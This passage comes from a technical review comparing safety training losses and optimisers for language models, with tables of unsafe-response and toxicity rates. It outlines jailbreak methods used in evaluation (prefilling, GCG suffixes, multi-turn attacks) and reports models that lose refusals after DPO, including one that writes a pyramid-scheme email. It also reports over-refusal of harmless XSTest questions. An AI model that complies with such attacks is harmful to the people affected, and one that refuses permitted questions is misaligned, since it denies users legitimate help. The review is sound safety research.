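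As training with the distance penalty made the models safer, they also refused more harmless questions, even though the training data contained no refusals. The questions came from XSTest, which contains 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful ones. Models trained on safe replies to toxic prompts showed the same relationship between safety and over-refusal. Lu and colleagues conclude that examples of refusals are not what causes over-refusal.

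The researchers tried to fix the problem by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained toxic words, with answers written by another language model. This made Llama 7B less safe. When they raised the penalty weight to compensate, the model began to give answers that were not in English. They suspect the machine-written data, but the penalty may be at least as much to blame, because the problem grew with the penalty weight and the loss does not specify what should replace a harmful answer.

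### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao and colleagues designed their dual-objective loss, DOOR, to avoid DPO's fading push on the safe reply and its lack of control over replies outside the pair. It has two separate terms:

$$L_{DOOR}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) + L_{NPO}(\theta)$$

The first term is the likelihood loss on a refusal $y^+$ that follows the first few tokens of a harmful reply, $y^-_{<k}$, so the model learns to break off an answer it has already begun. The second term is the loss from *Negative Preference Optimization* on the harmful reply. Unlike the DPO loss, the first term also lowers the probability of replies outside the pair.

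A variant called W-DOOR gives each word of the refusal its own weight. The weight is higher for words, such as "cannot", to which a safety-trained model gives a higher probability than the reference model does. This weighting addresses the refusal version of the problem that harmless words cause in toxic replies.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, plus ordinary Alpaca data. They then attacked the models in several ways. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. GCG, a suffix attack, adds a string of characters, found by automatic search, that makes the model more likely to comply. A multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages. The table gives the unsafe-response rates and the accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense,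 with Llama's figure before Gemma's.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG suffix | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% / 34.6% | 30.7% / 19.0% | 52.1% / 55.4% | 57.7% / 53.6% |
| Refusals only | 7.1% / 1.0% | 14.3% / 15.6% | 51.1% / 50.5% | 56.4% / 51.3% |
| DPO | 21.0% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 14.8% | 52.1% / 44.6% | 56.4% / 47.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% / 0.9% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% | 56.5% / 50.4% |
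| W-DOOR | 3.4% / 0.5% | 9.3% / 10.3% | 44.7% / 34.7% | 57.3% / 50.7% |

All four training methods used the inserted harmful beginnings, so they do not explain DOOR's advantage over DPO. The measured probabilities support the criticism of DPO. After a harmful beginning, the DPO model gave the words of the safe reply a lower probability than the original model did, although the DPO loss is meant to favour that reply. DPO also lowered Gemma's HellaSwag score by almost 6 points.

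Only W-DOOR on Gemma helped much against multi-turn attacks. The training data contained only single requests, and a better loss doesn't make up for situations missing from the data.

Zhao and colleagues also use refusal rates on XSTest to measure over-refusal. For Llama, the rate was 40.9% originally, 39.6% with refusals only, 40.7% with DOOR, 44.0% with W-DOOR and 45.6% with DPO. However, the original rate is close to 44%, the share of XSTest questions that are harmful, so the rates may cover all the questions, not just the harmless ones. If they do, a small rise could be an improvement.

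### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

The losses described so far act on the probabilities of words. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) instead use losses that act on the vectors a network computes internally as it reads a text. They wanted to know whether one objective could remove both dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, and the tendency to write toxic text.

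They adapted an existing method called RMU to target dangerous knowledge. It pushes the model's internal vectors for texts on the dangerous subject towards a random direction, which scrambles what it knows about that subject, and keeps the vectors for other texts close to those of the original model. When they applied their version to toxic texts, toxicity fell by only 2–3%.

They then built an objective specifically for toxicity. At several layers of the network, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic text from the vector at its last token. Each probe yields a direction $w_i$ along which toxic and harmless texts differ. If $h_i$ is the model's vector at layer $i$ for a toxic text, the loss is

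$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot w_i)^2$$

which is zero when the vectors have no component along those directions. Applied to nine layers, this lowered toxicity by 6–24% across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to draw toxic continuations.

Atil and colleagues attribute the difference to how models represent toxicity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between probe directions at different layers was mostly below 0.5, so no single direction captured toxicity throughout the network. Changing one or two layers had almost no effect, while changing three or more usually helped.

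To weigh safety against lost ability, the researchers multiplied the non-toxic share of continuations by the model's score above chance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This combined score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models. Standard RMU left it unchanged or lowered it. When trained on the objective for dangerous knowledge, Llama scored zero on the corresponding measure, which means its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

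These results show that a loss designed for one kind of harm can fail on another. It remains unclear whether the two harms always need different losses, because the paper does not test the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge. The probes and the toxicity judge were also trained on the same data set, which may make the new objective look more effective than it is.

Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B both became less toxic, even though the loss rose sharply during training at Olmo's late layers and climbed above 80 at some of Qwen's. For this loss, how well training minimised each layer's term was therefore a misleading measure of safety.

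### Negative examples compared with safe replies

Two of these studies allow a direct comparison between negative examples and good replies to toxic prompts. Lu and colleagues compared their penalty with Safety-Tuned Llamas, an earlier method that uses only the likelihood loss and trains on added safe replies written by a stronger language model. The table gives the number of harmful answers to the 518 test prompts after training with 1,000 or 100 safety examples. The figures for the two newer models come from Lu and colleagues' appendix.

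| Base model | Safe replies, 1,000 | Distance penalty, 1,000 | Safe replies, 100 | $-\log(1-p)$ penalty, 100 | Distance penalty, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 14 | 0 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 5 | 3 | 75 | 74 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 78 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 88 | 16 | 10 |

With 1,000 training examples, the choice of loss makes little difference except on the oldest and smallest Llama. With 100, the distance penalty works much better. Most of the difference comes from one test set of requests for hateful text, where Llama 7B gave 70 harmful answers after training on safe replies and 5 after training with the penalty.

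Tuning may account for part of that lead. Lu and colleagues searched for the best penalty weight for each model and number of examples, and for Llama 7B the weight rose from 0.83 with 1,000 unsafe replies to 9.0 with 100. The safe replies had no such weight, so as their number fell, they had less influence on training relative to the 20,000 ordinary examples. A fairer test would have repeated the 100 safe replies or given them more weight. But tuning can't explain the whole lead, because the $-\log(1-p)$ penalty also had tuned weights and did much worse on three of the four models.

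The advantage with few examples also largely disappeared when GPT-4o wrote prompts designed to get around the training. These prompts succeeded 63% of the time against a model trained with 100 unsafe replies and 70% of the time against one trained with 100 safe replies. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 20% and 60%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 46 attempts per model, but the gap with 1,000 examples is too large to be chance.

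DOOR provides the cleaner test, because it differs from training on refusals only in the negative term and the harmful replies that term needs. Adding the term lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by 5 percentage points on both models. It lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks by 1.6 points on Llama and 0.1 on Gemma, where training on refusals alone had already produced nearly all of the reduction. On multi-turn attacks, it helped Llama slightly and made Gemma slightly worse.

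Negative examples therefore tend to beat clean data, but the margin depends on what the clean data contain. The margin is large when the clean data include few good replies to toxic messages, and small when they include many that cover the situations attackers exploit. The form of the loss also matters, since training with DPO on both safe and harmful replies gave less resistance to prefilling attacks than plain training on refusals. In every experiment where the negative term worked, the model also trained on acceptable text, and either the likelihood loss or a term tying the model to its original version kept that text likely.

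## Experiments that keep the loss and change the optimisation

If better optimisation of a safety loss makes a model safer, then of two models trained on the same data with the same loss, the better-optimised one should be less toxic. The FlatGD paper makes one such comparison, and later studies have made similar ones with other losses. Some aim for flatter minima, others for a lower training loss or smaller changes to the model's weights. The loss isn't always held constant, because researchers often retune the weights of its terms for each optimiser, and some introduce a new optimiser and a new loss together. Part of a reported gain may then come from the change in loss.

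### FlatGD on BlenderBot

Khalatbari and colleagues trained five versions of the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot on parts of BAD, ProsocialDialog and the Build it Break it Fix it data. They trained the clean-data version only on the safe replies. Each model then generated five replies to every test conversation. The score is the share of conversations in which the ParlAI toxicity classifier flagged at least one of the five replies as toxic.

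| Training | ProsocialDialog | BAD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean replies only | 0.3607 | 0.3392 |
| CRINGE | 0.3756 | 0.1823 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.4000 | 0.2026 |
| Safety_loss | 0.0732 | 0.1418 |
| FlatGD (Safety_loss with gradient penalty) | 0.0375 | 0.0506 |

Only the last two rows are relevant to the claim about optimisation, because FlatGD is Safety_loss plus the gradient penalty. Adding the penalty lowered the score by 64% on BAD and 49% on ProsocialDialog.

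The paper does not give the number of test conversations, but almost all of its scores correspond to whole numbers of conversations out of 395 on BAD and 560 on ProsocialDialog. If those are the totals, the penalty reduced the number of conversations with a toxic reply from 56 to 20 on BAD and from 41 to 21 on ProsocialDialog. The first drop is about four times its standard error and the second is between two and three times, so the choice of test conversations probably doesn't explain either drop. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Khalatbari and colleagues report one result per model, and a second run with the data in a different order could give a different score.

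The score also depends on how much the five replies vary. If every reply had the same independent chance of being toxic, a score of 0.1418 would mean that 3.0% of single replies were toxic, and a score of 0.0506 would mean that 1.0% were. But a model that gives toxic replies 3.0% of the time would score only 0.03 if it answered each conversation with the same reply five times. A penalty that made the replies more uniform could therefore lower the score without making the average reply safer. The paper reports variety only as part of a combined trade-off score, so readers can't rule this out.

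Khalatbari and colleagues also claim that FlatGD generalises better to unseen toxic data. All five models had trained on part of both data sets, so the new test conversations contained kinds of abuse the models had already seen. The experiment therefore doesn't test the situation that motivated the method, in which users invent abuse that no data set contains.

CRINGE and unlikelihood did much better than clean data on BAD but slightly worse on ProsocialDialog. Khalatbari and colleagues attribute this to the lack of toxic replies in ProsocialDialog. They say that methods that contrast positive and negative examples do worse when one side is missing, whereas Safety_loss and FlatGD apply what they learned from the toxic replies in the other two data sets. This may explain why Safety_loss did so much better, since its reference models supply that contrast in every context. It doesn't explain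 why CRINGE and unlikelihood would do worse than a baseline that uses no negative examples, but both differences could be chance. With 560 conversations, CRINGE had about 8 more with a toxic reply than the clean-data model, and unlikelihood had 22 more.

Most of the gain from Safety_loss probably came from pushing the dialogue model away from the toxic reference, not from pulling it towards the clean one. The clean-data baseline, which was the same BlenderBot fine-tuned on safe replies, scored about 0.36 on ProsocialDialog, while the model trained with Safety_loss scored 0.07. If the clean reference behaved like that baseline, the pull towards it could not have lowered the score that far on its own.

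The paper offers much less evidence for why the penalty helped. It doesn't report the value of Safety_loss for either model, on training or test conversations, or any measurement of curvature or gradient size. Its only picture of a loss curve is a sketch. Khalatbari and colleagues nevertheless attribute the reduced toxicity to a flatter minimum and a lower test error, both of which they infer from the toxicity scores. The penalty could also have worked simply by giving safety more weight relative to likelihood, as discussed in the section on flatness.

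### ShaPO's headline results and its ablation

Yang and colleagues report more measurements for ShaPO, which applies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to preference losses. They first train a probe to tell safe replies from unsafe ones using the model's internal vectors, then select the 1% of neurons whose output vectors align best with the probe. On every fifth training step, they move only those neurons' weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, compute the gradient there and use it to update the whole model. They chose this design after finding that perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

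In the ShaPO experiments, four models were trained on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on held-out prompts from the same source and on four other safety benchmarks. Two classifiers, MD-Judge and one from Nvidia, labelled the replies safe or unsafe. MD-Judge labelled 26.57% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's replies unsafe after DPO, 2.76% after the token-level version of ShaPO and 1.13% after the reward-level version.

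Those headline figures suggest an enormous effect, but they don't isolate the optimisation. The reward-level version changes the loss too. It replaces the label that says which reply is better with a soft target,

$$t = \sigma\bigl(\beta_r\,[R(y^+) - R(y^-)]\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the score from a separate reward model, which its developers had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. A pair with two almost equally safe replies then has a target near 0.5, and a pair with a clear difference has one near 1.

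The base loss differs as well. Yang and colleagues say ShaPO can be added to any preference loss, but don't state which one they used for the headline rows. Their ablations indicate that reward-level ShaPO used Dr.DPO, because that combination has exactly the headline scores from both judges. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO that guards against unreliable labels by minimising the loss under an unfavourable change to the preference data. The base loss of token-level ShaPO remains uncertain, but it can't be plain DPO, because ShaPO with plain DPO left 27.32% of replies unsafe.

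The table collects the Llama 3 results that allow a comparison with and without SAM. All figures are unsafe-response rates according to MD-Judge.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.57% | 28.78% |
| DPO, SAM on all weights | 25.56% | 26.83% |
| DPO, SAM on selected neurons | 27.32% | 26.31% |
| DPO with reward model | 18.42% | 17.33% |
| DPO with reward model, SAM on selected neurons | 16.32% | 15.98% |
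| Dr.DPO | 4.39% | 3.72% |
| Dr.DPO with reward model | 3.38% | 2.25% |
| Dr.DPO with reward model, SAM on selected neurons | 1.13% | 1.30% |

With plain DPO, the selective version of SAM made no clear difference on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rate rose from 26.57% to 27.32%, a difference of six replies if the test set has about 800 prompts, as the percentages suggest. On the other benchmarks, which have thousands of prompts between them, the rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. The drop there was similar under the Nvidia judge, from 16.91% to 14.12%. SAM on all weights, which is closer to FlatGD's penalty, did slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly worse on the other benchmarks.

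This result modestly supports the idea that flat minima help models handle unfamiliar prompts. The gain appeared when the test data differed from the training data, although the theoretical guarantees for flat minima are weakest in that case.

The total fall from 26.57% to 1.13% is 25.4 points. Switching from DPO to Dr.DPO accounts for 22.2 of those points, the reward model for 1.0 and SAM for 2.3. SAM's contribution looks better in relative terms, because it removed two thirds of the unsafe replies that remained. When combined with DPO and the reward model, it removed only about a tenth. The absolute gains were similar, at 1 to 2.3 points in all four comparisons with a reward model.

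Other models may have gained more. For Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, the average unsafe-response rate on the four other benchmarks was 23.9% with Dr.DPO and 7.7% with token-level ShaPO. If that version of ShaPO was also built on Dr.DPO, SAM lowered the rate by 16 points, but this is a guess because the base loss is not stated.

### Curvature measurements in ShaPO

Yang and colleagues also measured the largest curvature of the loss on Llama 3, which Khalatbari and colleagues did not do for BlenderBot. The curvature was 25.2 in the base model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after token-level ShaPO. In the same order, a GPT model preferred 42.8%, 69.2%, 82.5% and 85.5% of the models' replies to the data set's own safer replies. Yang and colleagues conclude that flatter minima are associated with better alignment.

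Most of that fall in curvature, like most of the improvement in the win rate, occurred when the loss changed, without any method for finding flat minima. Only the last step could show the effect of SAM, and only if the base loss was Dr.DPO.

A lower DPO loss also reduces curvature by itself. The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where the margin $u$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the safe reply against the unsafe one. Its second derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which falls from 0.25 at $u = 0$, where training starts, to 0.045 at $u = 3$. A model that separates the two replies more widely therefore tends to be on a flatter part of the loss, whichever optimiser was used. ShaPO produced the widest margins during training, so its low curvature may result from fitting the pairs well. The curvature of the plain DPO models with and without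 SAM would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

ShaPO also takes longer to train. On Llama 3, with the same number of passes through the data, DPO and its variants took 46 minutes and token-level ShaPO took 89. Yang and colleagues did not give DPO extra passes to make up for this, although Foret and colleagues had given them to ordinary training.

### A second-order optimiser in SOUL

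FlatGD and ShaPO both search for flatter minima. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses information about the loss's curvature to try to minimise it more effectively. The paper studies unlearning, which means fine-tuning a model to remove certain knowledge or behaviour, and one of its three tasks is making a model less toxic.

Their approach derives from Newton's method, which divides the slope of the loss by its curvature to decide how far to move. In the one-weight valleys used earlier, the step is $h\theta/h = \theta$, so Newton's method reaches the minimum in one step in both the flat and the sharp valley. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 also reaches it in one step when $h = 10$, but its first step covers only a tenth of the distance when $h = 1$.

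The full calculation is impossible for a large model, so Jia and colleagues use Sophia, an optimiser that estimates one curvature value per weight. Its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(\gamma h, \epsilon)},\,1\right)$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $h$ is a running average of the estimated curvatures, and $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. The clipping keeps each entry between $-1$ and 1, which prevents huge steps where the curvature is close to zero. In these experiments, the curvature estimate is simply the squared gradient. AdamW, the ordinary optimiser they compare it with, divides by the square root of a running average of the same quantity. The two methods are thus more alike than the labels "first-order" and "second-order" suggest, and on one task their running times were also nearly the same.

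For the detoxification task, Jia and colleagues used 200 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and ordinary web text to preserve the model's abilities. They tried two losses. The first, GradDiff, applies gradient ascent to the harmful replies and the likelihood loss to the ordinary text. The second, which they call preference optimisation, applies the likelihood loss to both the ordinary text and refusals, such as an offer to talk about something more constructive. Despite its name, it uses no preference pairs. The table gives the average toxicity score from Toxic-BERT, a classifier, with AdamW's result before Sophia's.

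| Model | Loss | RealToxicityPrompts | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | GradDiff | 0.0744 / 0.0737 | 0.1048 / 0.0555 |
| OPT-350M | Refusals | 0.0491 / 0.0424 | 0.0460 / 0.0356 |
| OPT-1.3B | GradDiff | 0.0748 / 0.0561 | 0.0673 / 0.0618 |
| OPT-1.3B | Refusals | 0.0404 / 0.0335 | 0.0253 / 0.0165 |
| Llama 2 7B | GradDiff | 0.0708 / 0.0722 | 0.0989 / 0.0987 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusals | 0.0626 / 0.0528 | 0.0790 / 0.0443 |

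Sophia lowered the score in all six comparisons that used refusals. With GradDiff the results were mixed, and on Llama 2 both optimisers barely changed the untrained model's scores of 0.0710 and 0.1027. In one example, a user who has dropped out of school and can't keep a job asks what the model thinks of him. Both GradDiff models repeated the original insult, while the model trained on refusals with Sophia told him to move out and get a job.

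The biggest gain with refusals, from 0.0790 to 0.0443 on Llama 2, doesn't come from the optimiser alone, because Jia and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each optimiser. The weight on ordinary text was 1 with AdamW and 0.1 with Sophia, so refusals counted for ten times as much relative to ordinary text with Sophia. OPT-1.3B is a cleaner test because both optimisers used the same weight, learning rate and number of passes. There, Sophia lowered the toxicity score by 17% on RealToxicityPrompts and by 35% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also raised accuracy on a set of general tasks from 46.3% to 48.6%, so the drop in toxicity was not due to a loss of general ability.

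Training with GradDiff raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.5 to 30.9 with AdamW and 28.8 with Sophia, and lowered its accuracy on the general tasks from 48.2% to about 41% with either optimiser. Part of the reduction in toxicity may therefore reflect a general loss of fluency.

The same loss, GradDiff, failed more obviously on TOFU, a test in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. Switching from AdamW to Sophia lowered accuracy on the facts to be forgotten from 72.75% to 10.25%, a large improvement by that measure. But the model answered questions about those authors with strings of repeated brackets. It also began to answer a question about an author it was supposed to remember, then broke off mid-word and produced more brackets. Gradient ascent has no lower bound, so a more effective optimiser can make the model's output even less coherent. A toxicity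 classifier would probably rate such replies as safe.

Models trained with the loss from *Negative Preference Optimization* also produced gibberish on this task with either optimiser, so the optimiser wasn't the only cause. Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. When refusals were the target, models trained with either optimiser wrote readable sentences, and those trained with Sophia refused more consistently. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses second-order optimisation to raise the loss on harmful inputs, but does so to restore safety lost during later fine-tuning.

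### Sharpness-aware DPO in logit space

A low DPO loss doesn't determine where the probability taken from the rejected reply goes, and it often goes to replies that were already likely. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, investigated whether SAM can reduce this squeezing effect. They kept the standard DPO loss and perturbed only the weights of the output layer, which turns the model's internal vectors into token scores (logits). This adds almost nothing to training time.

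Their theory covers a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. They follow the difference between the model's probabilities and the target, and split it into components along directions of different curvature. If a direction has curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies its component by approximately

$$1 - \eta\mu\,(\lambda + \tilde\rho\lambda^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ depends on the size of the internal vector and $\tilde\rho$ is the SAM radius after rescaling. With $\tilde\rho = 0$, this is ordinary gradient descent.

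For a preferred reply, $\eta$ is positive and the difference shrinks. For a rejected reply, the model must move away from the target, which is equivalent to a negative $\eta$, so the difference grows, fastest where the curvature is highest. Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of the squeezing effect. A negative $\tilde\rho$ slows the growth, and a positive one speeds it up. If $\eta\mu = -0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$ are both constant, the component grows 2.2-fold over 20 steps with gradient descent, 3.0-fold with $\tilde\rho = 1$ and 1.6-fold with $\tilde\rho = -1$.

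In this notation, SAM should therefore use a positive radius for preferred replies and a negative one for rejected replies. Applying SAM to the whole DPO loss does this automatically, because SAM's perturbation raises that loss, which makes the rejected reply more likely. The push against a token with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$, so updates against rejected replies are gentler when computed at the perturbed weights than at the original ones.

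Luo and colleagues tested the prediction on two language models. They trained GPT-2 on comparisons between answers to questions and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on comparisons between summaries. In both, SAM made the preferred replies more likely than ordinary training did and stopped the model's most confident reply from gaining probability. With SAM, the rejected replies also lost probability more slowly.

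These pairs rank the quality of answers and summaries, so both tests use an ordinary preference loss, not a safety loss. With safe and toxic pairs, the slower decline in the rejected reply's probability would be a drawback, though it could still be worthwhile if probability taken from a labelled insult would otherwise move to an unlabelled one. The measurements also show that changing the optimiser can affect which model training reaches among the many with a low DPO loss. This benefit is different from reaching a lower loss, and neither FlatGD nor SOUL measured it.

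### Optimisation settings with the ordinary loss

These methods all add something to the optimiser or the objective. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) first changed only the ordinary training settings. They studied a different problem, in which a developer takes a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on harmless instructions. Earlier work had found that this makes the model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

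After training with the ordinary likelihood loss on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers, Llama 2 7B Chat gave unsafe responses to 15.96% of harmful prompts. Keeping the same loss but adjusting the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches per update and the number of passes through the data lowered this to 4.62%, with similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. A reply counted as unsafe if it contained no words from a list of typical refusals, so these percentages measure how often the model refused more than how harmful its replies were.

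The effect of further passes depended on the learning rate. At a high rate, the model moved away from its safe behaviour early in training and did not return to it, however long training lasted. At a lower rate, further passes reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.56% to 8.56%, and the MT-Bench score stayed the same or improved.

Kim and colleagues then added a running average of the weights:

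$$\theta_{avg} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{avg} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant slightly below 1, and the average starts from the original model. With $\eta = 0.99$, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. Using the averaged model lowered the unsafe-response rate to about 3% without any safety data.

This improvement is as large as FlatGD's, but it is hardly evidence that a model becomes safer when its loss is minimised better. The likelihood loss on harmless instructions has no term for harmful prompts, so lowering it gives no reason to expect more refusals. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the model stays safe while its weights remain within a region around their original values, and that large updates can move them out of this region while small, steady ones keep them in it. Staying close to the starting point helps only if the starting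 point is safe. BlenderBot starts from pre-training on Reddit, so it has to move away from its old behaviour.

The choice of data had an even bigger effect than the settings. Fine-tuning the same kind of model on 15,000 examples from Orca, another harmless dataset, produced no unsafe responses, and with 50,000 examples 0.19% of responses were unsafe. Kim and colleagues found that Orca resembles safety data slightly more than Dolly does, but the similarity was too low to explain the difference.

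### Comparing the gains

The table puts the main results side by side. The studies use different judges and prompts, so the relative changes are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Loss | Change in optimisation | Unsafe or toxic score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlatGD, BAD | Safety_loss | Gradient penalty | 0.142 to 0.051 | −64% |
| FlatGD, ProsocialDialog | Safety_loss | Gradient penalty | 0.073 to 0.038 | −49% |
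| ShaPO, PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO | SAM | 26.6% to 27.3% | +3% |
| ShaPO, other benchmarks | DPO | SAM | 28.8% to 26.3% | −9% |
| ShaPO, PKU-SafeRLHF | Dr.DPO with reward model | SAM | 3.4% to 1.1% | −67% |
| ShaPO, other benchmarks | Dr.DPO with reward model | SAM | 2.3% to 1.3% | −42% |
| SOUL, OPT-1.3B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Likelihood on refusals | Sophia | 0.025 to 0.017 | −35% |
| SOUL, Llama 2, PKU-SafeRLHF | GradDiff | Sophia | 0.099 to 0.099 | 0% |
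| Kim and colleagues, Dolly | Likelihood on harmless data | Tuned settings | 16.0% to 4.6% | −71% |

Changing how a safety loss was optimised usually reduced unsafe replies, sometimes by about two thirds, but in some cases it had no effect. The same method could help a lot with one loss and very little with another. SAM hardly helped plain DPO, and Sophia hardly helped GradDiff on Llama 2. The gains were more consistent when the loss specified a good reply, as it does in training on refusals.

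The studies also differ in how much of the causal chain they cover. FlatGD, ShaPO and SOUL all measure the replies, but none reports the safety loss on held-out conversations, which is the first step in the FlatGD claim. ShaPO comes closest by reporting curvature values and training margins, though the curvature values come from models trained with different losses. Luo and colleagues measured how training changes the probabilities of individual replies. This is more direct evidence of what the optimiser does, but they did not use safety data.

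Changing the loss often mattered more than changing the optimisation. Replacing DPO with Dr.DPO removed 83% of Llama 3's unsafe replies on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the same dataset, replacing GradDiff with refusals while keeping AdamW lowered OPT-1.3B's score by 62%. In Khalatbari and colleagues' experiments on ProsocialDialog, Safety_loss without any penalty scored 81% lower than CRINGE. The exception was BAD, where switching from CRINGE to Safety_loss lowered the score by only 22% and adding the penalty then lowered it by 64%. This is the strongest result in favour of the FlatGD claim, but it comes from a single reported run.

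## Experiments in which better optimisation made models less safe or the gain less durable

A preference loss can fall while the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train two chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The loss fell, but so did the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. The training data contained no ordinary requests, so a compromise between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

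The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal, and a separate ranking model chose between replies of the same kind. Because the models already refused most requests, both replies were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Most of the training therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Llama, for example, at first refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training on such pairs.

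The damage took only about 12 updates, from one pass through about 370 pairs in batches of 32. Razin and colleagues had picked the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, so a lower rate might have done less harm. But a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the damage.

### How a model trained to prefer "No" can answer "Yes"

Razin and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement. The preferred reply becomes less likely, but the loss still falls because the rejected reply loses probability faster. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to replies that mean the same as the preferred one, but dangerous if it moves to replies that mean the opposite.

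The effect also appeared with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never". In the steepest drop in OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

The cause is how a model scores tokens. It represents the conversation so far as an internal vector, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, such as being negative.

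Suppose the token vectors are $(-2, 0)$ for "No", $(-3, 1)$ for "Never" and $(2, 0)$ for "Yes", where the first coordinate runs from denial to agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1, -1)$, which points towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. The table shows an internal vector moving in that direction from $(-0.5, -0.5)$.

| | Start | After moving by $(0.5, -0.5)$ | After moving by $(1, -1)$ |
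|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 46.8% | 42.2% | 11.7% |
| "Never" | 46.8% | 15.5% | 1.6% |
| "Yes" | 6.3% | 42.2% | 86.7% |
| Odds of "No" against "Never" | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

The odds improve throughout, so the DPO loss keeps falling even as the model switches from denial to agreement. Real training also changes the token vectors, which helps "No" directly. But in Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it, so the internal vector moved mostly in directions unrelated to "No".

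In the one-word experiments, the reversal was often brief. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained an average of 40 percentage points in OLMo-1B, but after 25 steps lower-case "no" had gained the most, with 90 points. More optimisation therefore restored the intended meaning in this case, though not the exact wording. In the refusal experiment, the models were still less safe at the end of training.

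The theory covers every loss that depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities. These losses include DPO and its variant IPO, which targets a fixed margin between the replies instead of an ever larger one. IPO lowered refusal rates in the same experiment. The theory doesn't cover unlikelihood and CRINGE because they don't use pairs, but they can also shift probability to bad replies that nobody labelled.

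### Removing pairs of similar replies

For whole replies, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred reply, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected reply. The score, which they call CHES, is

$$\langle a, b\rangle - \|a\|^2$$

With $a = (2, 0)$, the score is 2 for a similar reply with $b = (3, 1)$ and $-4$ for a dissimilar one with $b = (0, 2)$. The higher the score, the more the preferred reply should lose.

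The measure was tested by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, with each group having a different score. The preferred replies gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more probability as the score rose. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the loss.

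They then compared three remedies for the drop in refusals: adding a likelihood loss on the preferred reply, using better pairs in which people had labelled one reply as a refusal and the other as compliance, and keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest scores. They adjusted the score for length in this filter because it tends to be higher when the rejected reply is long. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred replies.

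| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with likelihood loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
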